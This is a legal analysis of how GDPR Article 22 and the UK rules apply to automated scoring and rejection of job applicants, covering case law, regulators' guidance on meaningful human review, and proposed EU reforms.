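The comparison is less conclusive when a recruiter reads every application. Low scorers may do badly because she follows the score, or because the tool gives low scores to applications she would reject anyway. One way to tell is to hide the scores for a random half of the applications. Suppose she rejects 95% of low scorers when she can see their scores. The score has little influence on her if she still rejects 94% of them when she can't, but a good deal if she rejects only 75%.

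Most rejected candidates could not obtain any of this information, but they may not need it if German courts apply the Federal Court's presumption to hiring. A candidate would only have to show that a vendor sent her score to the employer and that a rejection followed soon afterwards, which will be true of nearly every scored candidate the employer rejected. The company she sued would then have to produce evidence that the score was not decisive, such as records of which applications recruiters opened, how long they spent on each, and how often they invited low scorers.

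The ruling on the base score is also relevant to hiring. Employers sometimes test a new tool by running it alongside the existing process without showing anyone the results. On the Federal Court's reasoning, those scores don't affect the candidates significantly, since nobody relies on them. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the test. The scores' legal status changes once a recruiter can see them, even if the employer still calls the project a pilot.

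### When the vendor is responsible

Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment extends beyond credit. Boardman and Lölfing report that the Hamburg data protection authority, among others, thinks it applies more generally to AI-based decision-making systems. They call this an overstatement because, in their view, the judgment covers only outputs that carry heavy weight and could significantly affect someone. If a score is one factor among several and does not determine the result, they don't consider producing it a decision. Genicot favours applying the judgment to any score or profile that one organisation produces and another uses.

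CMS takes a middle position. It considers many HR tools readily comparable to SCHUFA's scoring, but wants employers to check all three conditions for each tool. Its example of a tool outside Article 22 is Microsoft Purview, which can flag employees who may be taking data out of the company. CMS argues that Purview assesses actions rather than individual employees, and that a person must investigate before the employer warns or dismisses anyone. Only the second reason is convincing. Flagging an employee's actions as risky arguably evaluates her behaviour, which falls within the GDPR's definition of profiling. The investigation keeps the dismissal outside Article 22, provided that it really takes place.

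The two sides disagree less about candidate ranking than they seem to. The Court's reasoning doesn't depend on the score being about credit, and Recital 71 mentions e-recruiting in the same sentence as online loans. But someone still has to show that the employer relies heavily on the score. If an employer never reads applications below the cut-off, the vendor's score would count as a decision even under the restrictive reading.

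In hiring, the employer is usually responsible for the score as well as for the rejection. Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide the safeguards, and a hiring vendor is usually a processor, an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. SCHUFA, by contrast, is a controller in its own right, because it gathers data for its own business and sells scores to many clients. The Wiesbaden court accordingly asked about a score that passes from one controller to "a third-party controller" (paragraph 27).

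A candidate has the same protection when the vendor is a processor, but she has to turn to the employer instead of the vendor. The employer cannot tell her that the vendor made the decision, or excuse itself by saying it doesn't know how the tool works. The gap in protection that worried the CJEU could still arise in practice if the employer must explain a score it doesn't understand. Before buying the tool, employers should therefore make sure the contract entitles them to the information they need to explain its scores.

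If a vendor decides for itself why and how to use data, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. Pymetrics, for example, reused applicants' stored game results when they applied to other employers. A vendor that did this in the EU would look more like a credit agency than a contractor working for one client. A vendor that only trains its next model on applicants' data may well be a controller for the training while remaining a processor for the scores it produces on the employer's instructions.

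A vendor that is a controller has the same problem as SCHUFA, since its duties depend on how its clients behave. It can forbid clients to reject people on the score alone, but this is unlikely to help much if clients ignore the ban. It would do better to ask them what share of low-scoring applications their recruiters read, and to check the answer against its platform's usage logs.

Two companies can also have different defences for the same score. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz-notizen, summarises an Austrian case about the credit agency KSV1870. The data protection authority prohibited an unlawful scoring practice but accepted that the energy supplier in the case could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. In hiring, what justifies an employer's use of a score may likewise not justify the vendor's part in producing it.

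### Scores produced and used in the same organisation

When an employer builds its own ranking tool or has a processor run one, there is only one controller, and lawyers can read the judgment in two ways.

On the restrictive reading, the ruling doesn't apply to an employer that both scores and rejects applicants. The Court was concerned about "three stakeholders" (paragraph 61), and its formal answer mentions only a credit agency and a third party that receives the score (paragraph 73). Boardman and Lölfing suggest that there may be room to distinguish situations without a gap in protection. Such an employer has the information and makes the decision, so there is no gap. The only question then is whether a person had a meaningful part in the process as a whole.

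On the broad reading, the number of organisations is irrelevant. The Court had found by paragraph 50 that the score was a decision, based on the wording of the rule and on what banks did with low scores. It then said that the rule's purpose "corroborated" this interpretation (paragraph 51), which suggests that the interpretation did not depend on the purpose. A low score also harms a candidate just as much if the employer's own data team produced it.

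The Austrian litigation over job-seekers supports the broad reading. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed a system to estimate each job-seeker's chances of finding work and sort people into three groups. The grouping influenced the support they could get, and advisers could change it. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition later that year. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that calculating a person's chances could itself be an automated decision if the result was decisive for her grouping. The adviser's formal power to depart from the result did not rule this out, so the lower court had to look at what advisers did in practice. The AMS was the controller for both the score and its use, so no outside agency was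 involved.

In many hiring processes the two readings lead to the same result. If the employer's system automatically rejects everyone who scores below 0.5, Article 22 applies whether the decision is the score or the rejection. The readings differ when a recruiter considers every case and still follows the score nearly every time. Under the restrictive reading, Article 22 does not cover her decisions if her consideration was genuine, but under the broad reading, the score may already have been a decision when it reached her. Given the Austrian ruling, an employer in that position would be unwise to rely on the restrictive reading alone.

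### The pending case on payment methods

Another Austrian case may clarify which consequences are serious enough. *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the Dutch translation of a request to the CJEU from the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof), concerns the mail-order company Universal Versand (Case C-568/25). The company receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, about 90% of them on invoice or in instalments, which exposes it to the risk that the customer won't pay.

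When a new customer chooses one of these methods, the company's system automatically queries a credit agency. If the agency doesn't know the customer, the system refuses the payment method. Otherwise, the customer receives a red, yellow or green rating. The system refuses the method for red and accepts the order for green, while an employee reviews and decides the yellow cases. The company's privacy notice also describes an in-house rating that uses data such as age, address and the type of goods ordered. According to the notice, customers with a paid email account are less likely to default than those with a free one.

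A customer with a red rating can still place the order and pay by credit card or PayPal, so the appeal court held that the refusal did not affect her significantly. The VKI, an Austrian consumer association, argues that refusing instalments is comparable to refusing credit. The Oberster Gerichtshof leans towards the appeal court's view but was not sure it fits the SCHUFA judgment, so it referred the question to the CJEU. It also asked the CJEU when automation is necessary for a contract.

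*Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (Westphal, 2025) reported the request in November 2025. By early December 2026, the CJEU had not ruled and its Advocate General had not published an opinion. The ruling may not settle how Article 22 applies to in-house scores, because the company's system refuses the payment method without human involvement, and that refusal can count as the decision whether or not the rating behind it does.

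For hiring, the most relevant part of the ruling will be what the Court says about people who get a worse option instead of a refusal. Some employers don't reject low scorers but ask them to take an extra test or steer them towards a less attractive vacancy. If the Court accepts that a reasonable alternative prevents a significant effect, those employers could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The argument would be weak if hardly anyone who takes the extra test is hired, because the test would then give low scorers little real chance of getting the job.

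## Judging whether the human reviewer has real influence

Article 22 can apply even when a person looks at every application, because regulators ask whether the human involvement was meaningful. Davis and Schwemer think it would be absurd if any human presence in the process, however inconsequential, were enough to avoid the rule. A recruiter who decides is hard to distinguish from one who only confirms the AI's output, since both may produce the same list of rejections.

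### Three sets of guidance

The oldest guidance is WP251, a set of EU guidelines. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, adopted the final version in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed it that May. Under WP251, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and a person's oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data. The reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) also notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The controller's data protection impact assessment (the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing) should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

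In the UK, the 2025 reform put the idea into statute, so a decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The guidance was apparently still a draft in early December. The ICO says on the guidance's web page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), that it will withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one.

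The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has written the most detailed guidance. It published a consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and the final version on 23 July. The consultation text consists mostly of examples and questions for organisations, and the authority stresses that it is not a checklist. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a short summary of the final version, describes the same four parts as the consultation text: people, technology, process and governance.

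| Element | WP251 | ICO draft | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Record the stage at which people are involved | Before the decision applies to the person, while it can still change | Before the final decision; checking a finished result counts for less |
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Permission to overrule the tool, without obstacles in practice |
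| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Ability to make the decision, and a general understanding of the tool |
| Material | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | All the relevant data, with room to add what the tool lacks |
| Consideration | More than a token gesture | In every decision about a person | Enough time and attention for the case |

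The three largely agree, and an employer that satisfies the Dutch version will probably satisfy the other two. None is binding in the way a statute or judgment is.

### Timing

The ICO wants human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Suppose the tool scores an applicant at 0.43 on Monday, and the employer's system holds her rejection until a recruiter has read her application. If the recruiter reads it on Wednesday and either releases the rejection or invites the applicant to interview, the review is early enough. If the system emails the rejection on Monday night, Wednesday's review is too late, even if the recruiter is willing to reverse the result. A later review can be a valuable safeguard, but the Monday rejection was still automated.

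Holding back the rejection email until a recruiter has reviewed the application achieves little if the decision has already taken effect in some other way. For example, if the employer fills all 12 interview slots on Tuesday, a recruiter who reviews the application on Wednesday has none left to offer.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also considers what the tool leaves for the person to do. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies several pieces of data from which a person draws a conclusion. Human involvement is less meaningful when the person checks a finished label, especially if nobody knows how the algorithm produced it, though a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be enough. A tool that returns "do not recommend" resembles the first algorithm, so stronger evidence is needed that its reviewer has real influence.

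In earlier advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection to choose which cases an official examines. This works for fraud checks because the people the system passes over suffer no harm, but in ranked hiring the people passed over miss out on the job.

### Authority

The recruiter has authority if she can invite the applicant who scored 0.43 to interview and knows how to do so. Written permission in a policy document is not enough if the software has no button for it. In one Dutch example, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system.

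Fear can keep reviewers from overriding a system, just as the lack of an override button can. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job-seekers into categories, which advisers were formally allowed to change. The handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change. According to research that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, a trainer warned them against correcting profiles "because the Ministry will check it", and they rarely did so. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses the same case to show that formal authority doesn't guarantee real intervention. It also blames heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

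If recruiters can accept the tool's recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to justify overriding it, those with 80 applications left will tend to accept it. Asking them for a one-sentence reason whether they agree or disagree removes that difference and gives the employer better records. Managers can still check the quality of recruiters' work. The Dutch authority accepts that reviewers should answer for bad decisions, but it doesn't want employers to punish them for honest mistakes.

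### Competence

On the pymetrics platform, the score measured how closely an applicant's gameplay resembled that of people already in the role. A recruiter who thinks 0.43 means a 43% chance of doing the job well can't judge how far to trust it. If she knows what the score measures, she can see why someone with an unusual background might score badly and still be worth meeting. She must also know the job well enough to choose people without the tool.

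Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, doubts that reviewers can do much, arguing that they may catch only obvious failures because people cannot examine the whole process by which a model learns from data. If competence meant tracing how a complex model arrived at a particular score, hardly any recruiters would be competent.

Neither regulator asks for that much. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to understand in general terms how the tool reaches its results, and suggests testing whether they know which inputs matter most, how often the tool is wrong and which groups it flags more often. If one person can't master both the job and the tool, it suggests using a team. It also says that a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment.

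In hiring, a reviewer can often redo the assessment. A recruiter who has no idea why a language model gave a CV four out of ten can read the CV and grade it herself. This takes longer, but her judgment would be more independent than if she had read the model's explanation and found it plausible. The same approach fails for a tool that scores gameplay, because a recruiter can't tell from someone's reaction times whether they would make a good accountant.

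### Material beyond the score

A recruiter who sees only a name, a score and a red label has no basis for disagreeing with the score. If she also has the CV, the covering letter and the applicant's answers, she may discover that the low score reflects a two-year gap in employment, which the applicant spent caring for a parent.

Two examples about lateness suggest that WP251 and the Dutch text go further than the ICO on this point. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although it mentions no material besides the system's own data. In the example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The authority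 warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information is relevant.

A British recruiter who rereads only what the tool has processed might therefore count as having real influence, while a Dutch recruiter doing the same would have a weaker case. The difference matters less when the tool has processed the entire application. In that case the recruiter contributes by interpreting the same text differently, and perhaps by phoning the applicant about something unclear.

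But the recruiter shouldn't collect everything she can find. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need, and protects sensitive data such as health information more strictly. Searching an applicant's social media accounts would give her more material but could also create a new legal problem.

### Consideration of the individual candidate

A recruiter may have the time, authority, training and documents to disagree with the tool and still not think about the individual applicant. This thinking is the hardest element to prove, because the evidence for it is mostly in her head.

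The time a reviewer spends on a case is a rough guide to whether the review has real influence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that human intervention is less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, but it refuses to name a minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. A reviewer can see in thirty seconds that an applicant for a surgical post has no medical degree, but needs longer to decide whether a former teacher could manage a sales team.

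Even an attentive recruiter may defer to an algorithm's score. The Dutch authority describes an interviewer who concludes that a candidate lacks leadership, then learns that an algorithm has rated him nine based on his cover letter. She can't express her impression as neatly as a score, so she starts to doubt herself. If she drops her view for that reason alone, the score determines the outcome even though she considered the candidate.

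One way to check whether a recruiter has real influence is to ask why she rejected a particular applicant. An answer such as "The applicant has managed budgets but never staff, and this job is mostly managing staff" suggests that she considered the application, whereas "Not a strong match" could describe anyone with a low score. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, and a specific reason written down at the time is far better evidence than a recollection two years later.

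### Why spot checks and careful design do not suffice

Some employers accept that nobody reads most rejected applications but argue that people control the process in other ways. The ICO rejects two versions of this argument.

When staff check only a sample of the results, the decisions outside the sample remain automated, because the ICO applies its criteria to every decision about a person. This was true of the recruiter who sampled 40 of the 790 unread applications. If staff found a fault and reran the tool for everyone, that would help the applicants outside the sample, but the second set of results would be automated too.

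For the ICO, designing the system, choosing its criteria and setting the cut-off happen too early to count as human involvement in the decision, as with the pass mark that a manager set in advance. Entering the data is also not enough if the system then decides.

The employers have a point, because a thoughtful designer may well have more influence over who gets hired than a tired recruiter who has already read hundreds of CVs. But the designer exercises that influence by writing a rule before she knows who will apply, so she can't notice when it works badly for a particular applicant. Article 22 is about decisions on individuals, and the ICO's reading gives each applicant someone who might notice.

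Surveys about "checking" AI outputs should therefore be read with caution. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% said they check them significantly. Those figures don't show whether the organisations check every output, or whether they check outputs before acting on them.

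### The Uber judgments of 2021 and 2023

The main court test of these ideas concerns ride-hailing drivers rather than job applicants. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in two cases brought against Uber and one against Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer knew of no earlier case in which a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

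Uber did better in a case about four drivers whose accounts it had closed after accusing them of fraud. Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised risk team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The court accepted this explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

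(A different group of drivers won a short ruling the following month. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week. It was a default judgment, given without a defence from Uber, so it is little help in deciding what a proper review looks like.)

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers, holding that the decisions about them were based solely on automated processing. The fullest English account is *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. Uber again described the two employees and the protocols, which required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information. The process Uber described comes close to satisfying WP251, but the court found that Uber had not explained how the employees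 had influenced the decisions about these drivers. It also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber also offered no general evidence that the manual investigations by its risk team in Kraków were much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

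The fourth driver lost. He did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, and the court considered this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. Uber had also told him what it accused him of doing, whereas its messages to the other three gave no specifics.

Uber gave both courts nearly the same account of its procedure. The District Court accepted it as a description of what had happened, while the Court of Appeal asked for proof that the procedure had made a difference to these drivers. The appeal court's approach suits a rule about individual decisions better. Two employees can agree with the software every time, so requiring two signatures doesn't show that either person had any influence.

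The interview mattered as evidence that a person had considered that driver's case, so it does not follow that an employer must interview everyone it rejects. A job application already contains the applicant's own account, which the three drivers never had the chance to give. A recruiter who reads it and notes her reasons could probably prove without an interview that she considered the applicant's case. BDK Advokati draws the stricter lesson that people must be able to give their views before the decision. That would be sensible where an employer suspects an applicant of lying or cheating.

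The finding also determined who had a right to an explanation. The court limited the right to information about the logic of a decision to solely automated decisions, a limit Metikoš criticises in his case note, so the three drivers were entitled to this information and the fourth was not. That October the District Court held that Uber had failed to comply for two drivers, and it imposed penalties of €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU.

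According to Biber, in companion judgments on the same day, the Court of Appeal treated more routine processes at Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including ride allocation, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores.

### The Dutch fine of 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. It went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

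The case covers events from 2018 to 2022. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found Uber had automatically deactivated accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and both temporarily and permanently for low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in those decisions and concluded that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since ended the violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

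Uber disputes much of this. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to challenge a suspension. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, and said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts for that reason in 2021. The company has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine.

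The number of drivers may affect the size of the fine, but not whether a person decided each case. The logs for those 126 accounts should show whether someone did. If nobody at Uber opened a driver's file before the account closed, a policy promising human review won't help the company much.

The fine is less informative than the 2023 judgment about how good a review has to be, because the authority found no review at all. It is more informative about when a review has to happen. Uber argued that fraud suspensions were short and that people decided the permanent ones, which assumes that a temporary measure can wait for review. The authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, since a driver can't earn through Uber while it lasts.

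An employer that automatically puts low scorers "on hold" could face the same argument if those applicants' chances shrink while they wait. A two-day hold with every interview slot still open would probably not affect anyone significantly. But if the employer offers the job to someone else during the hold, the hold has the same effect as a rejection.

### Three borderline cases

If a recruiter reads every file but has followed the score 500 times in a row, her record suggests that she has little real influence but doesn't prove it. If she would independently disagree with the tool about one applicant in 100, the chance of 500 agreements in a row would be under 1% (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). So either the tool matches her own judgment extremely well, or the score is influencing her.

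It would help to know how many of the 500 were close calls. A tool that separates qualified nurses from people with no nursing qualification should agree with her nearly always. Agreement about 500 applicants who all scored between 0.45 and 0.55 would be much harder to explain. The most useful evidence would come from the tests that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests, in which reviewers decide some cases before seeing the tool's result and receive some deliberately wrong results. If she reaches the same conclusions without the scores and catches the planted errors, she is deciding, and happens to have a good tool. If she approves the errors, reading the files has made no difference. (Even if she passes, the score itself might still count as a decision on the broad reading of the SCHUFA judgment.)

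Another employer's system drafts a rejection for every low scorer and sends it after 48 hours unless a recruiter stops it. She has full authority to do so, and stops about one in 30. Those overrides prove that she influences some cases, but the other rejections go out whether or not she has looked at them. Her influence over those depends on what she did with each one. If the log shows that she opened and read an application within the 48 hours, letting the email go can be a genuine decision, although a short note would make that easier to prove. If she was on holiday that week, the system rejected everyone by itself. The employer could remove the doubt by having the system hold each rejection until she decides.

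In the last case, two people share the work. An assistant reads each application carefully and writes a short assessment, but has no power to decide. A manager has that power, but approves the whole list without reading any applications. Neither person's role would be enough alone. Together they might be, since the Dutch authority accepts that several people can be involved in one decision, but only if the assistant's work reaches the manager in a form that can change the result. If the manager's screen shows the assessments, and she has invited low scorers because the assistant recommended them, a person has influenced the outcome. If the screen shows only the scores, the assistant's assessments have no effect on who is rejected.

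## Choosing to automate: legal grounds and safeguards

An employer that discovers its software has been rejecting candidates on its own can either have a person decide those cases or leave them to the software and meet the legal conditions for automated decisions. In the earlier example, the ranking determined the outcome for 790 of the 850 ranked applicants, and reading their applications would take the recruiter another 39.5 hours. Whether her employer may leave those decisions to the software depends on where it recruits.

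One compromise is to automate only favorable decisions. The software moves high scorers to the next stage, and the recruiter decides about everyone else. This works if the next stage has room for everyone who qualifies, as an online test does. If there are only 12 interview slots and the software fills them all, the recruiter can't advance anyone else.

### The three exceptions in EU law

Article 22(2) of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The employer must be able to show which exception applies. It also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as it does for any use of personal data.

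The contract exception looks the most promising, since hiring ends in a contract, but it applies only if automation is "necessary". In WP251, the EU regulators interpret this narrowly. Automation isn't necessary if the employer could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, goes further in *Beyond Simplification*, arguing that automation must be indispensable to the purpose of the contract and that being efficient, scalable or cheaper isn't enough.

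The regulators nevertheless give a hiring example in which the exception may apply. An employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant applications. The rejected candidates never get a contract, but the regulators are satisfied if the employer draws up the shortlist with the intention of hiring someone.

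They don't specify how many applications are too many. At three minutes each, 30,000 applications would take one recruiter 1,500 hours, or about 40 weeks. The 850 in the example would take just over a week, which is tedious but plainly possible. Ten recruiters could review the 30,000 in about four weeks, so the limit depends partly on how much money a regulator expects the employer to spend.

The example also covers less than it seems to, because sifting out irrelevant applications is a more modest task than ranking 850 plausible people and dropping all but 60. An employer that relies on this exception needs evidence that the scores predict job performance, since software that can't tell good candidates from bad ones isn't necessary for hiring anybody. The employer should also have tried simpler ways to reduce the number of applicants, such as a clearly stated minimum qualification.

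Valid consent is hard to obtain from job candidates because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB calls it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, who are unlikely to feel able to refuse. If a candidate must agree to automated assessment to submit her application, her only alternative is to apply elsewhere. Her consent would be more credible if she could choose assessment by a person instead, with the same chance of an interview. But an employer that can offer this to everyone evidently has enough staff to read the applications, which would undermine any claim that automation is necessary for a contract.

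The remaining exception requires a law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, which has little to do with recruitment. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU added that such a law must itself respect the GDPR's basic principles, which limits a government's freedom to authorise automated hiring. A private employer should assume that it can't use this exception unless a specific statute covers its decisions.

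### Sensitive data

Under Article 22(4), even if an exception applies, the employer may not base an automated decision on special categories of data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. These categories include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The employer must have suitable safeguards in either case. An employer relying on the contract exception therefore also needs explicit consent or such a law if the tool uses sensitive data, and the doubts about candidates' consent apply here too.

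CVs often contain data of this kind. A candidate may mention chairing a branch of her union, volunteering at a mosque or taking a year off for cancer treatment. The CJEU reads the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they cover information that reveals sexual orientation only indirectly, such as a spouse's name.

A language model that grades the whole CV processes all of this. The employer can remove such passages first, or replace the CV with a form without questions that would prompt them. Removal will miss some passages, though, and it is hard to prove that a sentence the model read didn't affect the grade.

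### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether people have to invoke this right or whether it is a prohibition. Under the first reading, the employer can let the software reject all 790 candidates and has to act only if someone objects. Under the second, each of those rejections breaks the law even if nobody complains.

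The provision's wording and position favour the first reading, since it uses the word "right" and comes directly after the right to object in the GDPR's chapter on people's rights. But on that reading the exceptions make little sense, because an employer would hardly need explicit consent if it could go ahead until people objected. The reading would also leave most rejected candidates unprotected, since they don't know that software decided their case and so wouldn't know to object.

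EU regulators read the article as a prohibition in WP251, and the CJEU confirmed that reading in the SCHUFA judgment (paragraph 52). That reading applies to employers in the EU unless the legislature amends the article.

### Human intervention after the decision

An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must give candidates at least three safeguards under Article 22(3): human intervention, a chance to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Human intervention is the most important, because there is little point in contesting a decision if only software reviews the complaint. If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide the safeguards.

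*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on the British version of these rules, warns organisations not to confuse human intervention with human involvement. Meaningful human involvement keeps a decision outside the rules on automation, while human intervention comes after an automated decision and covers only the candidates who ask for it.

The reviewer needs much the same authority and training in both roles. The employer should give the reviewer all the data the system used, and the ICO also expects the reviewer to consider anything new the candidate sends. A help desk that can only explain the score doesn't meet this standard, and neither does running the same application through the tool again.

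The ICO asks for a suitably qualified reviewer, but not necessarily an independent one. The recruiter who chose the cut-off could therefore review the rejections it produced, though a colleague with less invested in the tool would be a better choice. The employer should record how the person reviewed the case. Spot checks don't count here either, because the candidate has to start the review.

Employers in both the EU and the UK have a month to respond to a request for human review, and can take two more months if the request is complex. If interviews take place a week after the rejections go out, a reviewer who sides with a candidate in week three is too late for her to be interviewed with the others. For the safeguard to work, employers should keep an interview slot or two free, or deal with requests before they fill the list.

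### Why review on request corrects few mistakes

Suppose that 40 of the 790 people the tool rejected were as good as the people who got an interview. Suppose also that one in 20 rejected candidates asks for a review, whether or not they were wrongly rejected. The employer then receives about 40 requests, two of them from people it should have interviewed. A perfect reviewer would reinstate both, but the 38 wrongly rejected candidates who didn't ask for a review would stay rejected.

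These figures are invented, but a better reviewer would not change the result, because reviewers can correct only the cases that candidates ask them to review. If the wrongly rejected candidates were four times as likely to ask as in the example, eight would ask and 32 would not. Even that seems optimistic, because a candidate doesn't know the other applications and so can't tell a mistake from strong competition. She may also prefer to spend the time on her next application.

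A request for review can help an employer find mistakes in other cases. If the reviewer finds that the tool misread a foreign diploma, someone should check every rejected applicant with a foreign diploma, whether or not they complained. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. Infrequent changes don't show that the system is accurate. In the example, only two of the 790 rejections were overturned, although there were 40 mistakes.

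### The British rules since February 2026

A British employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. The lawyer Erskine-Fox (2026) writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a rejection sent on 4 February 2026.

Article 22A defines the decisions the rules cover. Article 22B sets tighter limits for sensitive data, Article 22C lists the safeguards, and Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation, for example on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

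Under these rules, the employer in the example could let the tool reject the 790 without showing that a recruiter was unable to read them. It would still need a legal basis, most likely its legitimate interest in recruiting efficiently, and would have to weigh that interest against those of the candidates. If the tool uses sensitive data, the employer needs explicit consent, unless the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and also meets a test of substantial public interest. Those conditions resemble the old ones, so the reform changes less for a British employer whose tool reads whole CVs, which can contain sensitive data.

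The employer must tell candidates about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These duties apply to every significant, solely automated decision, and the ICO says that organisations must apply them consistently, not at their discretion. British law thus depends far more on the safeguards than EU law does, which is a problem if few wrongly rejected candidates use them.

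### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a looser rule for the EU as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital law. (A separate part of the package, which delays some AI Act deadlines, is already in force.) The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22(1) with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the same three situations as now. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

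Rewriting the prohibition as a permission changes less than it appears to. Automated decisions outside the three situations would still be unlawful, and the change would end the argument that candidates have to invoke the rule. EDRi fears that automation would come to seem normal rather than exceptional. This concern has some merit, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

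The change to the contract exception would matter much more in hiring. In recital 38 of the proposal, the Commission explained that a controller could automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated solutions were equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one. An employer would therefore compare its tool only with other tools, not with a recruiter. Since an employer must always choose between applicants before hiring one, it could nearly always argue that the decision was necessary, whether it had 850 applications or 30,000.

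The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026, and also opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Later that month, the Council's Presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, circulated a first compromise between the governments. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Presidency had deleted the Article 22 amendment and recital 38. EDRi welcomed the deletions in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package.

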